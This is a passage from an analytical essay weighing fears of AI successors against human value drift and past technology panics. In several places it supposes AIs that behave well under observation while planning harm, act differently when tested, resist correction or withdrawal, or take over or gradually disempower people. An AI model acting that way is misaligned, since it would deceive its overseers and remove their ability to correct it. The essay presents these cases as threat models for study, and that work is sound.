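He also thinks people could provoke the revolt they fear. Because owners can copy AIs so easily, he expects competition to push an AI's wage down to roughly what it costs to run. Owning an AI would then be worth little more than hiring one, so people could free their AIs at small cost. He thinks the main danger is that they will be too frightened to do so. Peter Salib makes a related proposal in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), arguing that AIs will have less reason to attack if they have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. His reasoning comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Rights make peace more rewarding, but only as long as people have something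 that AIs want to buy, or enough force to deter theft.

### How far values can range

If a drug left people wanting nothing but paperclips, they would be as alarming as a machine with the same goal, so the alarm depends on how strange the goal is. Garfinkel argues that human biology pulls values in certain directions and that AI values need not be pulled the same way. This is a claim about which kind of successor is more likely to end up with strange goals.

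Hanson has granted that AI could in principle hold any values. But when told that human desires are much less pliable than an AI's, he replies that he sees much less difference, because culture makes humans quite pliable too. History partly supports this view, since people have given up sex, comfort and their lives for a cause. Still, no known society has stopped caring about food, children, company and status all at once.

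Yudkowsky and Soares expect something far stranger, a mind "almost absolutely different from anything that humans evolved". Their argument depends on how hard it is to predict from a mind's training what it will later want, and two readers of Hanson's reply debated this using the example of sweeteners. Falk Lieder thinks our taste for them was predictable, because animals have crude detectors for things that helped their ancestors survive, such as sugar, and a new substance can set off the detector without doing any good. Researchers could therefore predict similar failures in AI systems and guard against them. Erich Grunewald answered that this reasoning works for ice cream but not for a peacock's tail, and even less for poetry, chess or monasticism. We can use it to predict that a trained mind will probably go astray somewhere, but not where, and an engineer would need to know more to decide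 what to guard against.

Another reader quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders have selected ruthlessly against aggression, so most dogs are gentle, and companies and regulators now put similar pressure on chatbots. Boudry judges domestication by whether humans control reproduction. By that standard house cats are only half domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. The comparison may be less reassuring for AIs that design their own successors with little human checking, since they would be more like cats. Breeders can also select only on behaviour they see, which is enough for dogs but may not be enough for AIs that could behave well now and plan to cause harm later.

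In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson expects AI values to drift along with ours while AIs are a minority of the economy. Once AIs dominate it, he expects the drift to continue with less human influence. He still thinks our AIs would differ from an alien civilisation's AIs as much as we now differ from those aliens' biological ancestors. He expects AIs to have values similar to ours because they must fit into a human world, so his reasoning is strongest for early AIs and gets weaker when AIs hold most of the power.

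### Barnett and Shah on shared background

The fullest argument about whether AI values would differ from those of future humans took place in the comments on a blog post. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, evaluates the future from the standpoint of a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being. He finds only weak reasons to think that AIs with human preferences would produce more well-being than AIs without them. Few humans are total utilitarians. Most people, for example, want wild habitats left alone even where intervening could make the animals better off. AIs that learn from human writing would probably pick up human moral concepts, even if they didn't acquire human preferences.

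The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had warned against thinking of AIs as our children. He found it just as realistic to compare them to corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett replies that achieving an odd goal can still satisfy whoever has it. He does not see why a person's wish for a luxury watch should be much worthier than an AI's wish for a paperclip, if both feel pleased when they get it.

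Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment at Google DeepMind, disagreed, and *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies* preserves much of the exchange. He began with a toy model. Suppose a million sets of values fit humanity's general moral concepts, and one of them is "Rohin's values". Humans hold a thousand of these sets, including his. An AI with human values then gives his values a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI instead draws S sets at random from the million. The chance that his is among them is S in a million, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. Whatever S is, the expected weight of his values is 1 in 1,000,000, a thousandth of the weight the AI with human values gives them. He concluded that anyone who has values should prefer keeping the present mix to drawing a new one, other things being equal.

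Barnett asked whether the same reasoning applied to the next generation of humans, whose values are also unknown. He argued that trusting them because they are human seemed to assume that moral values are innate, and that humanity's record was not reassuring, since utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago and might disappear again. Shah granted that a future generation devoted to war and slavery would be pretty bad. But he expected his values to correlate more with those of future humans than with those of unaligned AIs, because he shares much more background with the humans. He said this doesn't require innate values, because some values may suit many human cultures without suiting AI cultures.

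Barnett then listed other changes that would bring in minds with less of our background: genetic engineering of humans, uploading people into computers, or conscious aliens arriving through a portal. He argued that the same worry would count against all of these, yet none is clearly bad from an impartial point of view. Shah was not troubled by the first two, because he expected engineered and uploaded people to keep values close to his. The aliens worried him more than an unaligned AI of human ability would, because people would have less control over them. But they worried him less than unaligned AI in general, because they were not superintelligent.

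Shah's answers suggest that he cares about correlation and power and has no special dislike of machines. He accepts uploads, which run on computers, but fears the aliens, which are living creatures. Barnett's list is a better objection to people who would reject any successor that shares less of our background, no matter how many of our values it kept.

Barnett and Shah realized late in their exchange that they had pictured different AIs. Barnett used "unaligned" to mean AIs that companies would still train to be polite and useful, and whose preferences would differ from their users' only in the way employees' preferences differ from their employer's. Shah replied that he might well agree with Barnett if this would happen by default, and that he would call it fairly successful alignment. Much of their dispute was therefore about how alien an AI would be if researchers did no special work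 on alignment. Barnett's comparison with employees, like his comparison with children, does not account for differences in power.

An essay from Forethought goes further than Barnett and makes a case for handing the future over to AIs that pursue the good. It concedes that the outcome might be alien to human values, but calls this "not a unique downside", since values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway. It also suggests a compromise in which present values govern the region of space around us, while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible. Someone who only wanted to protect people now alive could accept this compromise, so anyone who refused it would have to care about what happens in galaxies that no one alive today will ever see.

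### A worked example

A simple model with illustrative figures shows how much depends on the correlation. Suppose that successors pick their favorite of 1,000 possible futures, and that their ratings of these futures and ours each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The best of 1,000 random draws from such a distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so that is how highly the successors would rate their chosen future.

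We would usually like it less than they do. The value correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (opposed). If the ratings are jointly normal, then

expected value to us = value correlation × 3.24

The same rule explains why very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but not as tall as they are. To add human drift, suppose our descendants start with a correlation of 1 and lose a tenth of what remains in each generation, so that after n generations the correlation is 0.9 to the power n.

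| Value correlation | Expected value to us, in standard deviations above the average future | Generations of human drift needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | about 5 |
| 0.35 | 1.13 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | about 22 |

Hanson's critics can point out that an AI whose values have a correlation of 0.1 with ours would immediately bring about a change in values that human drift would take 22 generations, or about 550 years, to produce. Until then, the human future would be better by our standards, and at first about ten times better. Anyone who cares mainly about the next century or two would have good reason to fear the AI more.

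Hanson can point out that 550 years is short compared with how long civilisation may last, and that after that the human future is worth no more to us than the AI's. If change ran fifty times faster, as he expects, the same drift would take 11 years. His critics also have to show that AIs would start near 0.1. If AIs inherited enough of our culture to start at 0.6, they would be about as close to us as our great-great-great-grandchildren.

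The assumption of steady shrinkage matters a great deal, because it lets human values drift until nothing of ours remains. If biology instead kept the human correlation above 0.4, and only the part above this floor shrank by a tenth each generation, the correlation would still be about 0.46 after 22 generations. The human future would then be worth about 1.49 to us, nearly five times as much as before. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Garfinkel is therefore about whether there is a floor and how high it is.

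The model also assumes that somebody chooses the future. Hanson thinks competition has mostly determined the course of history. If so, successors might get a future that doesn't suit anyone's values very well, including their own. The model also measures outcomes against the average future, so if most of the 1,000 options are lifeless, a result slightly above average is close to worthless. And it leaves out the people who might die during a takeover, which for most of us would be the main objection.

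### The fragility of value

The most disputed assumption is that the correlation stays the same however extreme the options are. Yudkowsky has long argued that value is fragile, so a future could lose one part of what we care about and become worthless. Carlsmith collects his examples: successors without boredom might replay a single perfect experience for ever, successors without a wish for contact with reality might put everyone into pleasant simulations, and successors without concern for consciousness might build a thriving civilisation in which no one feels anything.

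The more formal version extends Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree well on ordinary options but hardly at all on extreme ones. In the bell-curve model, searching a million futures instead of a thousand raises the best option from 3.24 to about 4.86 standard deviations above average. With a steady correlation of 0.6, our share rises from 1.94 to about 2.92. If the correlation fades to nothing at the extremes, the longer search lowers our share to that of an average future. Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because someone would have to show when and why the correlation breaks down. Grace has objected that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference, since removing boredom altogether may do far more damage than a typical small error.

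The substitution test causes the most trouble here because real people already fail Yudkowsky's standard. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a simulation. Scott Alexander compares moral systems to Bay Area train lines that share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Under every moral system, stealing from the poor is wrong, but taken to extremes, one system leads to filling the universe with rats on heroin and another to singing hymns forever inside enormous cubes of semiprecious stone.

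The usual explanation of how an AI's goals would go wrong also seems to fit people. Soares expects the first AI minds to be tangles of makeshift parts, and their final goals to depend on how they resolve their contradictions. Yudkowsky adds that false beliefs lead to failure in a way that wrong goals do not. Carlsmith asks which part of this is not true of humans. If tiny differences in values ruin everything, then each of us should distrust everyone else's values, and even our own after a good book has changed them slightly. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds this view. Yudkowsky thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclipper.

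So the fragility of value does not, by itself, make AI a special case. Defenders of the idea also need to show that human values are similar enough to one another to avoid the problem, perhaps because humans would agree after long reflection. A commenter who joined Shah in arguing against Barnett expects thoughtful humans to converge to a large extent, and expects less convergence between himself and AIs. Carlsmith calls the general assumption of convergence strong, convenient and so far undefended. The assumption also helps Hanson, because if differences between humans do little damage even at the extremes, the differences between us and AIs that learned from our writing may do less damage than the theory predicts.

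### Concentrated power and speed

Value is fragile only if someone is powerful enough to push the world to an extreme. People have never had to decide who should rearrange every galaxy. The worry would certainly remain if Stalin had the AI's abilities and no rivals. Real dictators have needed soldiers and tax collectors, and they have all eventually died.

An AI could escape those limits partly because it can be in many places at once. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that human expertise takes years of training and nobody can copy it directly, whereas an AI can be copied for the price of the computing power. If a million copies of one AI held a third of the posts in the army, the banks and the power stations, they might never act together, but if one had a dangerous flaw, the others would probably have it too. Human descendants vary, which limits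 the harm any one kind of mistake can do.

Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with several competitors close behind the best one in each field. He points out that innovation has mostly come in small steps, and he doubts that better tools for coordination will favour AIs much over humans. If he is right, no single system will get the chance to act alone. But even with many suppliers, if most firms hired copies of the same four or five models, the economy could have millions of AI workers with only four or five characters among them. Copies that worked for rival firms might still compete as hard as human employees do.

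Speed matters in a similar way because faster change leaves less time to notice mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues describe how societies slowly develop "antibodies" to new dangers, as they did with spam and are still doing with social media. Culture could change too fast for these defenses to develop. This worry would also apply if human advertisers and preachers produced the change, so it isn't specific to AI. Hanson's point about clock time does little to address it, since courts and habits work at human speed.

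### An economy that does not need people

Hanson regards a sudden takeover as implausible, but one of the more worrying accounts of AI doesn't require one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves steadily and no AI ever plots against anyone. They call this gradual disempowerment. They start by explaining why economies, cultures and governments now serve people reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human work and thought. They treat this dependence as the more important safeguard, one we hardly notice because we have never lived without it.

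In the American economy, for example, consumer spending is about 70 percent of output, and workers have received about 60 percent of output for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because thousands of strangers find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and she can pay for it mainly because she does useful work herself. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work more cheaply, there may be few tasks left to move on to. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that don't, so even managers who disliked the change would have to go along with it.

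Governments depend on people in a similar way. They have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, and the paper cites research that links this need to mass schooling and wider political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence the rules in ways that make them richer still. The paper concludes that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

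For culture, the paper uses an idea close to Hanson's. Beliefs need human hosts, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AIs could also become hosts, and an idea might then spread without benefiting people. A small example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so the character ended up in the text that companies use to train later models. Some models from other companies now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

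Hanson hopes that competition among AIs will eliminate ruinous values, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that competition would favour whatever AIs can easily understand and pass on. Both could be right, because a culture might adapt well to a world of AIs while getting worse for humans.

Here the substitution test replaces AIs with a small clan of genetically engineered humans who do every job at a hundredth of today's wages. Everyone else would still lose their income and most of their bargaining power. The concern is therefore that others would no longer need our work. Most rich countries treat retired people fairly well even though nobody needs their work. One reason is that workers expect to grow old themselves, which AIs would not. Votes and savings also protect the retired, but they could protect people in a world of AIs only if the law still held.

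Hanson also considers this danger. He divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else, which is nearly all of us. If AI took most jobs quickly, he says, most of that last group would lose most of their wealth, and many might starve without charity. He proposes insurance that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs, funded by a worldwide portfolio of the assets that would then be valuable. He prefers this to a basic income funded by local taxes, because the new industries might cluster in a few countries. The insurance is a sensible response to a sudden loss of wages, but it would work less well in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where policyholders would have to collect from companies and courts that no longer needed them.

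The paper separates two outcomes that people fear to very different degrees. In relative disempowerment, humans stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they no longer decide the world's direction. The paper compares this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce remarkable art but have little say in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Hanson also expects that humans may no longer be central, and he notes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if AIs earned their position by the same rules that now apply to people. His comparison with descendants seems fair for relative disempowerment, since every generation that lives long enough hands over to another. The comparison does not cover absolute disempowerment, because older people do not normally expect their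 successors to make food unaffordable for them.

How likely any of this is depends on whether people would let it continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. People who were losing their wages might well interrupt that progress, especially early on, when they could still vote and strike. Kulveit and colleagues answer that growth and apparent prosperity could hide this loss of power until votes and strikes had stopped working.

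### Outcomes that nobody can undo

Ordinary drift leaves people who can regret it and change course, as the grandmother's great-grandchildren could by going back to church. This is part of why we can bear to leave the world to the young. Extinction would leave nobody to change course. A human government that ruled the whole world and could never fall would be frightening for a similar reason, so permanence passes the substitution test, since it is frightening whether the rulers are people or machines.

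AIs seem more likely than humans to make one set of values permanent. Human rulers die, and their heirs usually want something slightly different, while an AI could copy itself unchanged. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the cruellest societies of the past depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that ran without people would not have this weakness. A human dictator with an army of obedient AIs could also avoid depending on people, so some of the danger comes from the technology, whoever is in charge.

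If Hanson is right that people will have a long time to respond to what AIs do, they should find most mistakes while they can still correct them. The disagreement is about how much warning people will get. Decades of small, visible mistakes by misaligned AIs would give people a good chance to correct them. But if the first serious mistake comes from a system strong enough to resist correction, people may get no second attempt, and they will have learned little about that system from the average behaviour of earlier AIs.

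### Successors without experience

If everyone moved into computers, one by one, and the uploaded people talked and joked just as before but felt nothing, most of us would think that something terrible had happened. These successors would have human memories, manners and even values, so the worry is about their lack of experience. Hanson lists doubts about AI experience among the beliefs that go with partiality towards humans. Some people may hold such doubts because of that partiality, but whether AIs have experiences is a question of fact.

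Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that unaligned AIs will probably be conscious. Octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor with us was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it may be a common result of intelligence. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information, which does not depend on being alive. Barnett concludes that even a civilisation of paperclip-makers might enjoy its work.

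Shah is less sure. Evolution had to produce a brain that could learn and think at the same time, and pleasure and pain may be how it did so. AI training usually uses a separate program to measure the system's errors and adjust its internal settings, and the system never receives the score. Shah gave about a 20 percent chance that something along these lines is right, and called the number very made-up. In the passages Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine could feel joy but think its makers would have to build in that ability carefully. Hanson thinks joy is likely to be common.

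Even if AIs have experiences, those experiences might have little value. The commenter on Shah's side argued that nearly all the value in the future will come from beings who deliberately try to create good lives, because deliberate effort achieves so much more than accident. With the same computing power, two such beings who disagreed slightly about what makes a life good could easily produce results that differ a hundredfold in value by the standards of one of them. Barnett saw no reason why happiness that AIs pursued for selfish reasons should count for less.

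A reader of *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* suggested that some of Hanson's opponents don't think of AIs as having values, but picture something like "grey goo", an imaginary swarm of tiny machines that turns everything into copies of itself. The reader asked Hanson whether he would be happy with a future in which automated factories built self-driving Teslas and there were no humans anywhere. If someone expects that from AI, the comparison with grandchildren fails, because grandchildren with dreadful values would still be people.

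## Past alarms about new technology

Many people who think fear of AI is overblown argue that AI will probably turn out fine because earlier generations panicked about novels, radio and comic books and nothing terrible happened. The same history would support Hanson if those panics were really about young people growing up with strange values. But people have also raised alarms about lead, mercury and radiation, and many of those alarms were justified.

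A technology panic is a wave of public alarm about a new technology, out of proportion to the harm later found. By this definition, nobody can be sure they are living through one, because the harm has not had time to appear. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) uses the term more loosely for any period of intense public worry about a technology, whether or not the danger is real.

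### How panics repeat

Orben's title refers to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder up a hill for ever, though it rolled back down each time. Her cycle has four stages. In the first, a new technology spreads quickly, especially among the young, and adults start to worry. They tend to assume that technology shapes society and that society has little influence over it. They also link the new technology to a trend that already troubles them, such as violence or depression among teenagers.

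Orben explains how the worry grows using the idea of a moral panic, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen described in 1972. In a moral panic, people come to see a person, group or thing as a threat to society's values. Crude stereotypes of it spread, and editors, politicians and religious leaders condemn it and offer solutions. Eventually the panic fades or drops out of public view.

In the second stage, politicians take up the cause, because defending children wins them attention, and they pay scientists to find answers. In the third stage, the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory of how media affect people, so what they learned about radio doesn't help them much with television. Each time, they first ask whether the technology harms children in general, and only later which children, which programmes and in what circumstances. In the fourth stage, the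 answers arrive too late to guide policy, and by then people are worrying about a newer technology.

According to Orben, the public stopped worrying about radio, comics, television and video games because people moved on to the next technology, not because evidence calmed them. So the fact that nobody worries about radio any more does little to show that the worry was wrong.

Familiarity can also end a worry. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. If that holds for AI, today's children will fear it less than their parents do, whether or not it is dangerous. The study cautions that its findings should not necessarily calm fears about any particular technology. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes a similar pattern in worries about privacy, which arose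 over early portable cameras and again over drones and wearable devices before people got used to them. But people who stop minding when strangers photograph them may still have lost some privacy.

### Novels, radio and comics

As novels became popular in the 18th century, critics complained of reading addiction and "reading mania", which they linked to recklessness and immorality. In Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), the hero shoots himself because he can't have the woman he loves, and Leipzig banned the book for fear that readers would copy him. Much of the wider complaint was about values, such as the worry that a daughter who had read many love stories might refuse the husband her parents had picked.

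Radio spread much faster. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous, had worse health and slept more poorly. Preston blamed the dramas, though nervous children may have been more drawn to them. Other critics objected that radio came between parents and children. The director of the Child Study Association of America wrote in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out". Orben points out that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

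The next alarm was about comic books. In 1954, when Americans were worried about juvenile crime, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comics contributed to many children's "maladjustments". He compared society to a bad gardener who looks for the fault in each sickly plant instead of spraying the whole field. His book, which the sociologist C. Wright Mills praised in the *New York Times*, helped bring about laws restricting comics. Teenage aggression continued, and adults later blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

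These three fears involved value change to different degrees. Critics of novels often feared that young people would want different things from life. Preston's concerns were mostly medical, and a child who can't sleep is badly off by anyone's standards. Wertham's fear was in between. He thought comics tempted children into crime, but most teenage thieves still object when someone steals from them, so they have broken a rule they share with others more than they have adopted a new one.

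Still, many of these episodes seem to involve worry about who the young will become. *Social media and moral panics* groups social media with Victorian "penny dreadfuls", pinball machines and the horror films that the British press called "video nasties". It interprets the reaction to social media as a sign of "deep-seated anxieties about social change and the types of people it begets". This supports Hanson's view that new technology revives an old unease about successors.

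The unease was less clearly mistaken. Suppose that novels did help persuade young Europeans to marry for love and disobey their fathers. Then the critics' prediction came true. We call their alarm a panic because we are the descendants they were worried about, and we like marrying for love. People who look back on a fear about changing values usually hold the changed values themselves, so they will nearly always decide that no harm was done. The long list of laughable panics is therefore weak evidence that value drift is harmless by the standards of those who feared it.

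This problem doesn't arise with fears of death or injury. If a technology poisons people, they and their ancestors will agree that it did harm. The fear that AI will kill everyone is of this second kind, so how the fear of novels turned out has little bearing on it.

### Warnings that people ignored

The record for poisons is very different. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects cases, including leaded petrol, in which people had good reason to act and did not. When American officials held a one-day hearing on leaded petrol in 1925, many experts warned that it would damage health, and an equally effective additive made from alcohol was available. The industry chose lead anyway. For several decades, the industry and the researchers it paid were the main source of information about the risks. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s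 and 1970s that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. When countries phased out leaded petrol, lead levels in children's blood fell quickly.

In Minamata, Japan, the chemical company Chisso released mercury compounds into a bay where local people fished. Doctors identified the resulting disease in 1956, and investigators attributed it to the factory's waste, but the government did not stop the pollution or ban eating the fish. Chisso knew what it was releasing and obstructed research. It stopped using the process that produced the waste in 1968. Medical experts believed that the poison could not pass from a mother to her unborn child, so at first they missed the cause of serious disabilities in many children.

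The philosopher David Collingridge gave one reason for such delays in 1980: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, the rest of society has adapted to it, and change has become slow and expensive. His argument counts against the common advice to wait out a panic. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, told policymakers to hold off new laws aimed at generative AI until the "hysteria" had died down. Waiting would be sensible if it meant a delay of only a few months, but with leaded petrol the delay lasted half a century.

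The agency chose most of these cases because the warnings had proved right, so the cases show that governments can ignore good warnings, but not what share of warnings are good. For its first volume, in 2001, the agency asked authors when the first credible scientific warning of each hazard came and what regulators did next. The editors also invited industry to submit examples of precautions that proved needless, but received none they could use. The 2013 volume tried to fill this gap.

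### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for cases in health and the environment that somebody had called a false alarm. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization or, where there were none, by national agencies or in scientific journals.

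A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave scientists "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain; asbestos in schools; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones; genetically modified organisms |
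| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer; the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes and cancer |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976; saccharin; food irradiation; a disease of maize |

Of the 32 alarms classed as either real risks or false alarms, 28 were right. That share is too generous, because the table does not count the scare over the MMR vaccine and autism as a false alarm. Large studies found no link, but the scare was left out because no regulator restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the share of real risks would fall to 28 out of 43, or 65 percent. If another 32 risks, which are disputed, also turned out not to exist, it would fall to 28 out of 75, or 37 percent. Even that would be high for a list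 made up entirely of alarms that somebody had dismissed.

Critics also doubt the 28. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) answered an earlier version of the review. He praised the idea of counting false alarms but objected that the criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For instance, the review sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as causes. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators class as generally safe, which suggests Cox has a point. A commentary from Cambridge Network also questions the sorting and calls the agency's report highly political. Hansen and Tickner themselves say other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

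A smaller sample gives a result in the middle. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971. By the time he studied them, the science had settled in many of the cases. According to a review in *Resources* of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 warnings valid and 13 not. The two samples are not independent, because Mazur's book was one of the main sources for the 88 cases. Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning would prove valid. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from government officials or campaigners, and were more likely to appear when no other health scares were in the news. The amount of hype did not help distinguish valid warnings from false ones.

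An alarm can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. In January 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford's advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm, but they do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. Fear of AI could also turn out to be mistaken but reasonable.

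### Two changes the public is said to have rejected

Hanson's examples of rejected technologies are nuclear power and human genetic engineering. In his view, people usually tolerate strange futures because they don't quite believe in them. But about fifty years ago, they thought they could see a nuclear future unusually clearly, and they "basically voted no". He worries that people have now had a similar glimpse of a world of AIs through chatbots, and will vote no again.

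The decline of nuclear power in the United States, one of the 88 cases Hansen and Tickner discuss, had a lot to do with money. By September 1974, power companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned nuclear plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had delayed 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made construction loans expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had predicted. The accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for turning the public against nuclear power, did not happen until 1979. Public opposition explains only part of the decline, though it may have raised costs by leading to delays and stricter rules.

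To the extent that people rejected nuclear power out of fear, they mainly feared accidents, radiation and waste. Few worried that it would change their grandchildren's values, and even someone who approved of the values of the young could object to living near a reactor. Nuclear power is therefore a better example of the public turning against a vivid technology than of people fearing that their descendants will be different.

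Human genetic engineering fits Hanson's theory better because it would change the descendants themselves. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Some of the objections were about safety, since a careless edit could give a child a heritable disease. Anyone who still objected to a perfectly safe procedure might dislike the idea of designed people or worry that only the rich could afford it. Hanson's theory explains the first objection more easily than the second.

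### Which past alarms AI resembles

In the second half of September 2026, several writers called fear of AI a panic. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, described it as a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism". Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, compared it to the Salem witch trials and to the response to Covid. The title of Lind (2026), *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, also makes the Covid comparison.

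Covid is an odd comparison for this purpose. Hammer complains about lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates, but the virus killed millions of people. If AI is like Covid, governments should take care not to overreact, but the danger is real.

Some critics list failed prophecies of doom. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the think tank CSIS, mentions the population bomb, peak oil, and a pundit who warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. It counts this warning as a failure because Covid killed 7 million people in three years. But in 2022 the World Health Organization had estimated that the pandemic led directly or indirectly to nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years. The pundit predicted a terrible pandemic just before one arrived and was wrong about the deaths by a small multiple, which is more useful than what most forecasters manage.

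Lists like this have a further weakness when the feared outcome is human extinction. If a warning of extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to record it, so all past warnings were bound to look false to us, however well founded they were.

In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot compares AI doom to apocalyptic tales, in which a corrupt world hears a prophecy and then goes through a time of trial before humanity's survival is at stake. The likeness may help explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. The true story of Minamata also begins with a warning that the powerful ignored, followed by years of suffering.

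Choosing a comparison is difficult partly because "AI" covers many things. Lind argues that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce and war, and that existing laws can mostly deal with them. Fears of AI can also be sorted by use. Picardo (2026), in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, writes mainly about schools, and warns that policies written in alarm will outlast the alarm. The worry that pupils will stop thinking for themselves has a lot in common with earlier worries about novels and television. ConnectSafely's *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics* lists the fears that moral panics usually share, which are for children, bodies, morals, privacy, minds, jobs and relationships, but does not include the fear that a machine will take control from its makers.

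People in those panics also tended to fear for someone else. Orben notes that the critics, journalists and researchers seemed "interestingly immune" to the corruption they described. Wertham, for example, read many comics himself but worried about their effect on children. Someone who thinks a misaligned AI could kill everyone counts himself among the possible victims, so his fear is more like a fear of poison.

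But the comparison with poisons is not exact either. Scientists could feed saccharin to rats and measure lead in blood. Researchers can test AI systems too, but an advanced system might behave differently when it knows it is being tested. If the fear is correct, an AI might also try to stop people from withdrawing it, which a banned chemical could not do. Mazur's signs are inconclusive. Some warnings about AI come from ordinary research at recognised institutions, which is a good sign. Others come from campaigners and appear when the news is full of other alarms about AI, which are both bad signs. A fair estimate should probably draw on each record, but give little weight to the panics about young people when the feared harm is death.

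### Machine successors and warnings from builders

A few earlier alarms were specifically about machines taking our place. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He did not expect the machines to kill anyone, and thought that people would probably be better off as their pets. In the future he described, people lost only their position above machines. Butler still called for a war to destroy every machine, though he was partly joking.

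For Hanson's argument, this is a very clear case of fear of successors as such. It cannot have been a response to evidence about computers, because they did not exist yet. Newspapers took up the theme when the first electronic computers appeared in the 1940s. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, quotes a description of the computer as a "controlled monster" that might soon become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs".

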